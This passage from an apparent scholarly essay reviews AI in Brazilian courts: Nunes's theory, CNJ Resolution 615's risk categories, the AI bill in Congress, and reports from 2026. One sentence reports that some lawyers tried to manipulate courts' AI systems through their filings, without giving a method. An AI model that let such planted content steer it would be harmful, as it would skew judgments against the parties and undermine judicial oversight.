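Other contributors write about limits that would apply even to accurate software. Alexandre Bahia's eight-page chapter connects introducing a robot judge in Brazil with *reserva legal*, the principle that certain matters need a statute. The Constitution makes legislating on procedure a federal power, but the rules on AI in the courts, now including those on AI-drafted decisions, come largely from CNJ resolutions. If the principle applies to robot judges, neither a court nor the CNJ could introduce one on its own authority, however well the software performed.

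Luís Manoel Borges do Vale writes of a legal prohibition on using unsupervised algorithms in machine decisions. In machine learning, "unsupervised" describes software that finds patterns in data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. A program trained on labelled judgments counts as supervised even if no judge reads its output, so a prohibition in this technical sense would not by itself keep a person in charge.

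The prohibition could also cover useful tools if it went beyond decisions. Latent semantic analysis, which Nunes proposes for finding the cases behind a precedent, is an unsupervised method. Vale's title limits the prohibition to decision-making, which would allow Nunes's proposal as long as a person decided what to do with the results. Vale contributed a second chapter, on a cooperative model for building algorithms and the problem of applying binding precedents automatically.

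Ferrari and Becker link a right to explanation with the right to be heard. Brazil's 2018 data protection statute lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. They can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures used, subject to trade secret protection.

Such an explanation tells the parties what produced a result, whereas the reasons that article 489 demands justify the result in law. Software can write plausible reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached the result. In the bank example, the customer might read a well-reasoned judgment on the legality of the charge and never learn that the system had put her in the wrong group. To contest that error, she would need the explanation before her time to appeal ran out.

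Valentini could accept a statute, restrictions on certain algorithms and a right to explanation, since he also calls for regulation to bring the technology into line with the democratic state. He disagrees with Nunes's school about who should apply the law to the individual case. Nunes's position is stronger for contested cases, in which the parties may dispute what kind of case they have. Valentini's proposal is more convincing for routine claims with undisputed facts, provided a dissatisfied party can have a judge review the case afresh.

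### Athos and the making of precedents

Part V also contains a chapter by Sanseverino and Marcelo Ornellas Marchiori on Athos, a system in use at the STJ, and its impact on the formation of qualified precedents. Athos groups similar appeals, which helps the court spot questions that recur often enough to deserve a binding answer. Sanseverino and Marchiori both worked on managing precedents at the STJ, so the chapter gives an insider's view and doesn't replace an outside evaluation.

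Of the systems in the book, Athos comes closest to Nunes's proposal for finding the cases behind a precedent. It shows that the distinction between deciding and assisting can mislead, because a program that groups appeals decides none of them but can affect which questions the judges notice and which appeals they choose to represent the rest. If it misses a group, lower courts may decide those cases in conflicting ways. If it puts different disputes together, one legal thesis may govern people whose cases nobody has argued. The parties therefore have an interest in knowing how the system formed a group, even though the STJ's judges write the thesis.

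### The companion volume

Nunes, Werneck and Lucon extended the theme to other countries in *Direito processual e tecnologia*. The first edition has 29 chapters, divided into a Brazilian and an international part. Although the subtitle refers to the technological turn's worldwide impact, 18 of the chapters are in the Brazilian part. The second edition, published in 2024, has the same chapter titles and grew only from 864 to 880 pages.

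Bahia and Diogo Bacha e Silva ask what role remains for statutes and judges in the age of AI. Flávio Pedron and João Sérgio dos Santos Soares Pereira write that judicial automation needs supervised human analysis of the specific case. Nunes and Hugo Malone ask whether it is right to describe courts as a mere service.

The international part gives Brazilian readers research that many would otherwise have to read in English. Ten of its 11 chapters are translations, and the other is in Spanish. Ethan Katsh, the ODR pioneer on whom Nunes relies, writes with Orna Rabinovich-Einy about disputes over blockchain transactions. Ayelet Sela writes about nudges in online courts. Willemien Netjes and Arno Lodder ask whether e-Court, a Dutch system for resolving debt claims online, violated the law or was a blessing in disguise. In the final chapter, Natalie Byrom discusses how to measure whether online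 courts succeed, an empirical problem that few of the Brazilian titles address.

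## Reception of the idea and its test in Brazil's courts

Some people in Brazil write about a technological turn without discussing Nunes's argument. *Diálogos entre processo civil e tecnologias emergentes* (2020) is João Marcos Senna's master's dissertation on the turn, written at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. Brazilian proceduralists often divide the history of their field into stages, each with its own view of what procedure is for, and they disagree about which stage they are in. Senna asks how the turn bears on that disagreement. He finds several approaches in use side by side, but concludes that the turn is closest to pragmatism, which broadly means judging legal concepts by their practical consequences.

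Senna asks how the spread of AI, blockchain and similar technologies affects the theory of procedure. He sets out to compare four schools, which do not include Nunes's own, democratic constitutional proceduralism. The choice of school could change the verdict on a given system. A pragmatist would see much merit in a platform that settles disputes quickly and keeps its users, as eBay's did. Nunes would first ask whether both sides understood their position and could influence the result.

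Paulo Torres da Silva, Eduardo Val and Wilson Eccard connect the term "technological turn" with digital exclusion in a paper in the conference volume *Governo digital, direito e novas tecnologias II* (Saleme, Bezerra and Freitas, 2024). They call electronic files only the first, "instrumental" stage of the turn, which is close to Nunes's scheme. But they build their argument on two philosophers of digital culture. Byung-Chul Han thinks digital media break society into a "swarm" of people pursuing their own interests, while Pierre Lévy thinks they let people pool what they know.

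Otávio Morato de Andrade engages with Nunes's argument, but as his co-author. Their 2023 article applies the theory to Brazilian court systems without testing it very rigorously.

### Who gains and who loses out

Reformers describe the history of access to justice as a series of waves. Torres da Silva and colleagues ask whether technology is the sixth wave or a new obstacle. Lévy had faced a similar worry, that a "virtual agora" for politics would serve only an elite. He replied that ordinary computers would be enough, that the tools were getting easier, and that people only had to learn to use them, not build them. Torres da Silva and colleagues think this may suit Europe but not Brazil, where access to the internet is unequal. They add that a blind person with a connection may still be unable to use a digital court. They also expect an economic analysis to favour digital courts despite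 the harm to people left offline.

Andrade and Nunes report that 44 courts, with about two thirds of the country's judicial offices, had adopted the "100% Digital Court", in which every step of a case, including hearings, takes place remotely.

Nunes's reply is to design procedures better. In 2023 he called for procedures that people find intuitive and inviting, written in plain language and adapted to their needs. That would help someone who has a phone but cannot follow a legal form, though not someone with no internet connection. His theory supports a stronger reply, because a procedure designed around its users can include a staffed counter, as in British Columbia. Torres da Silva and colleagues go further, arguing that equal access depends on combining court digitisation with public policies that get people online.

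Another objection is that repeat litigants gain most. Nunes concedes that they tend to, and his own example of bots that make low offers is strong evidence for it. He answers that courts can also use data to trace a mass of suits back to the company whose conduct caused them.

Courts may not use their data that way. In June 2026 Fachin said that AI would help identify abuses of procedure without replacing judges, according to Brasil 247. Such software could flag a lawyer who files thousands of copied petitions, or a bank whose unlawful charges led to thousands of genuine ones. Nunes's approach requires courts to look for both. The copied petitions are easier to find because the court already holds them, while much of the evidence about the bank is in the bank's own records. A court that started with the copied petitions would therefore strengthen the bank, which already had the advantage.

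### Is the turn inevitable?

Nunes calls the course of technology in law unstoppable and rejects what he calls "irrational rejectionism". Sociologists of technology have long disputed such claims, though not in response to him. In a well-known 1984 article, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined how the bicycle got its modern form. The high-wheeled model appealed to athletic young men but seemed dangerous to many others, and the safer low-wheeled design prevailed only after years in which different groups wanted different things from a bicycle. On their account, technology has no course of its own that explains which design wins.

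A strong version of Nunes's claim is also harder to defend because the European Union closed its ODR platform and Brazil's CNJ has banned some uses of AI.

Nunes could reply that digital technology is here to stay but its form remains open. There would be little point in urging jurists to build systems around the citizen if that form were already fixed. His attack on rejectionism then becomes a warning that jurists who refuse to deal with AI leave others to design it. The warning is sensible, but it is not a reason to accept any particular system. A lawyer may have rational grounds for opposing AI drafts of criminal judgments.

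### From Resolution 332 to Resolution 615

The CNJ issued its first general rules on AI, Resolution 332, in 2020. According to Senna, these rules did not come from the Code because jurists knew little about AI while Congress was debating the 2015 text, which dealt with electronic procedure in a short chapter and left most of it to the CNJ. Senna sees the CNJ's growing legislative role as one sign of a crisis in the field.

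Nunes considered the 2020 principles important but insufficient until they governed practice. In their 2023 article, Andrade and Nunes call the resolution pioneering, but say an empirical study that Nunes co-wrote for the research foundation FGV found that enforcement of its ethical rules was still quite limited.

CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced the earlier rules and sorts AI systems by risk. In the preamble, the CNJ explains that it wrote the earlier rules for the case-management software of the time and that generative AI called for new ones. Courts had 12 months from publication to bring existing systems into line.

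| Category | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Predicting crime from someone's personality or behaviour to justify a decision; recognising emotions from biometric data; producing results that nobody can review | Courts may not develop or use the system |
| High risk | Weighing evidence; reaching a conclusion on how a law or precedent applies to particular facts | Impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring |
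| Low risk | Grouping cases; finding relevant precedents; jurimetric reports for judges; drafting text on a judge's instructions | Registration and periodic review |

Most of the tools Nunes recommends for precedents are low risk under this scheme. But the CNJ describes jurimetric reports as material for judges and precedent detection as internal support for the court, while Nunes wanted such reports to help the parties as well. The risk categories do not prevent courts from sharing their reports, but the CNJ does not require them to.

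The rules on drafting are harder to apply. A system that reaches a conclusion about the law and the facts is high risk, while one that drafts a judgment is low risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, supervises the system and settles the final version. In the bank example, the use is low risk if the judge decides that the charge is unlawful and asks the software to write this up. It is high risk if the judge uploads the file and asks who should win, even if the two drafts are identical.

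Another low-risk category covers any task that only prepares for a high-risk one. Summarising testimony could fall under it, since the summary helps the judge prepare to weigh the evidence. But a summary that leaves out a witness may determine the outcome before the judge begins.

Judges and court staff may use commercial language models, preferably through access that the court provides and monitors. If the court has no tailored system, they may take out a private subscription, provided they have had training and inform the court. The CNJ bars external models from high-risk tasks. It also bars them from processing confidential documents unless the documents are first anonymised or equivalent safeguards are in place. The judge must guide, check and review the output and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it.

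A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision can choose whether to mention it in the text, so the parties may never learn of it. The court's internal system must log the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The log need not include the prompts the judge typed, though these may be the only record of whether the judge reached a decision before the software generated one. To protect privacy, the CNJ requires the systems that courts buy to offer the option of not storing prompts, or of deleting them.

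Resolution 615 therefore partly addresses Nunes's complaint. It imposes duties from a system's design to its retirement, and courts must discontinue any system whose discriminatory bias they cannot remove. Courts must report an incident within 72 hours of identifying it. A national committee can reclassify systems, order audits and set deadlines for corrections, which partly answers the question of control that Nunes left open.

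Enforcement is still weak. The committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character", although it may refer them to a body that can act. The Bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, who speak for those affected, have seats on the committee but no vote. The optional disclosure is worse by the standard of democratic constitutional proceduralism, because parties cannot contest something they don't know about.

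### The bill in Congress

A statute could change these rules. In May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338/2023, a bill to regulate AI across the economy and the state. The version the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments, sets obligations according to a system's level of risk (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies then held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

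The Chamber has been slower. Its president postponed the vote in June 2026 because deputies were still drafting their text and wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. In late August, during an election campaign, Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur (the deputy in charge of the text), according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). By then the bill had been in the Chamber for about 20 months.

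Until Congress legislates, the CNJ's resolution governs the courts' use of AI. Andrade and Nunes describe this as a general tendency in Brazil to regulate below the level of statute and so avoid a complicated legislative process. This allowed the CNJ to respond to generative AI while Congress was still debating. But elected legislators have yet to choose between optional and compulsory disclosure, and that choice affects a constitutional guarantee.

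### Transformation or faster routine?

Roberto Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, moved from a domestic violence court to a civil one in 2025. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he moved only because he was willing to explore AI, given the "absurd" volume of work and the huge amount of repetition. He discussed AI openly with his staff, and they built a workflow around it. He says that they do not delegate blindly and that he has always insisted they check everything.

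Corcioli's account fits the CNJ's rules and appears to describe automation. The same office handles the same kinds of cases, and the parties go through the same steps. The software helps with a shortage of time, as the Rio tax pilot did.

Other events of 2026 are harder to describe as courts doing the same work faster. In September, O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026) reported that a court order in Santa Catarina had been issued with the instructions to the AI still in it. Whoever approved the order apparently missed them, so the human review that Resolution 615 relies on probably failed to catch an obvious error. One order does not show how often this happens, but it shows that a party may learn by accident that AI was used in its case.

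Motta reports that few judges who use AI disclose it, but most of those who do not are not breaking any rule. If the CNJ wants more of them to disclose it, it will have to change its rules.

Tavares (2026) reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that some lawyers in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba have tried to manipulate the courts' AI systems through their filings.

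Pedro Feu Rosa, an appeal judge in Espírito Santo, thinks the courts are wasting a historic opportunity. In an interview with Rangel (2026) in *IA no Judiciário*, he criticised their disorderly use of AI and called for a change of mentality that would simplify justice. Andrade and Nunes had given a similar warning three years earlier, against using new technology only to handle disputes in ways that predate the explosion of digital data, with a view of litigation tied to old practices.

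The courts' own use of AI in 2026 seems mostly to speed up routine work. Faster drafting by judges does not change how a dispute reaches the court, what the parties learn about their position or whether they could have settled it sooner, which are the changes Nunes looked for in ODR and in his 2023 programme.

But speeding up routine work can still create problems for legal concepts. The duty to give reasons rests on the assumption that the reasons in a judgment are the judge's own, or at least that the judge has adopted them. When software writes much of the text, a party may need to know what the judge had decided before using it, and a court may need a rule on keeping prompts as part of the record. Brazilian procedure has no settled answer to either problem. If the turn is understood as a change in concepts, the evidence from 2026 that this change is necessary is stronger than the evidence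 that it has happened.

### Could a machine judge?

In 2023 Andrade and Nunes wrote that the aim was not to give a machine the power to judge, not least because that was unfeasible at the time. They reported that software was not yet precise enough for fully automated analysis and, drawing on a 2019 article, added that it could not weigh ethical values in the circumstances of each case. They saw "extraordinary" legal uses for ChatGPT but warned that it could invent answers and present them with great confidence.

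Much of this is now out of date because language models can answer each argument in a petition, though they still make mistakes, as judges do. Lack of ability is no longer a convincing reason to rule out an automated decision in a routine suit over a bank charge. It remains a better reason in cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth, or on values about which judges disagree.

In the article, Andrade and Nunes also argue that fundamental rights must restrain every misuse of power, including algorithmic power, and they call for a "technological constitutional due process". This argument does not depend on what software can do. Even if a machine were right in every case, the parties would still need a real chance to influence its decision, and someone would have to be accountable for it.

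Software might do better on influence than Nunes's school expects. A court could run a model many times with one of the customer's arguments in the file and many times without it, then compare the results. If the results never differed, the argument probably had no effect, though it may have been a bad one. Nobody can run this test on a judge. Running it on a model would require access to the model and a record of how the court used it, and the present rules don't guarantee the parties either.

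Responsibility is the harder part to automate. A party can appeal a machine's ruling, but the machine holds no public office and cannot be disciplined. Resolution 615 therefore makes the judge responsible for every word. This works if the judge has time to read the draft and is willing to reject it. Judges with the most cases have the strongest reason to use AI but the least time to check what it writes.
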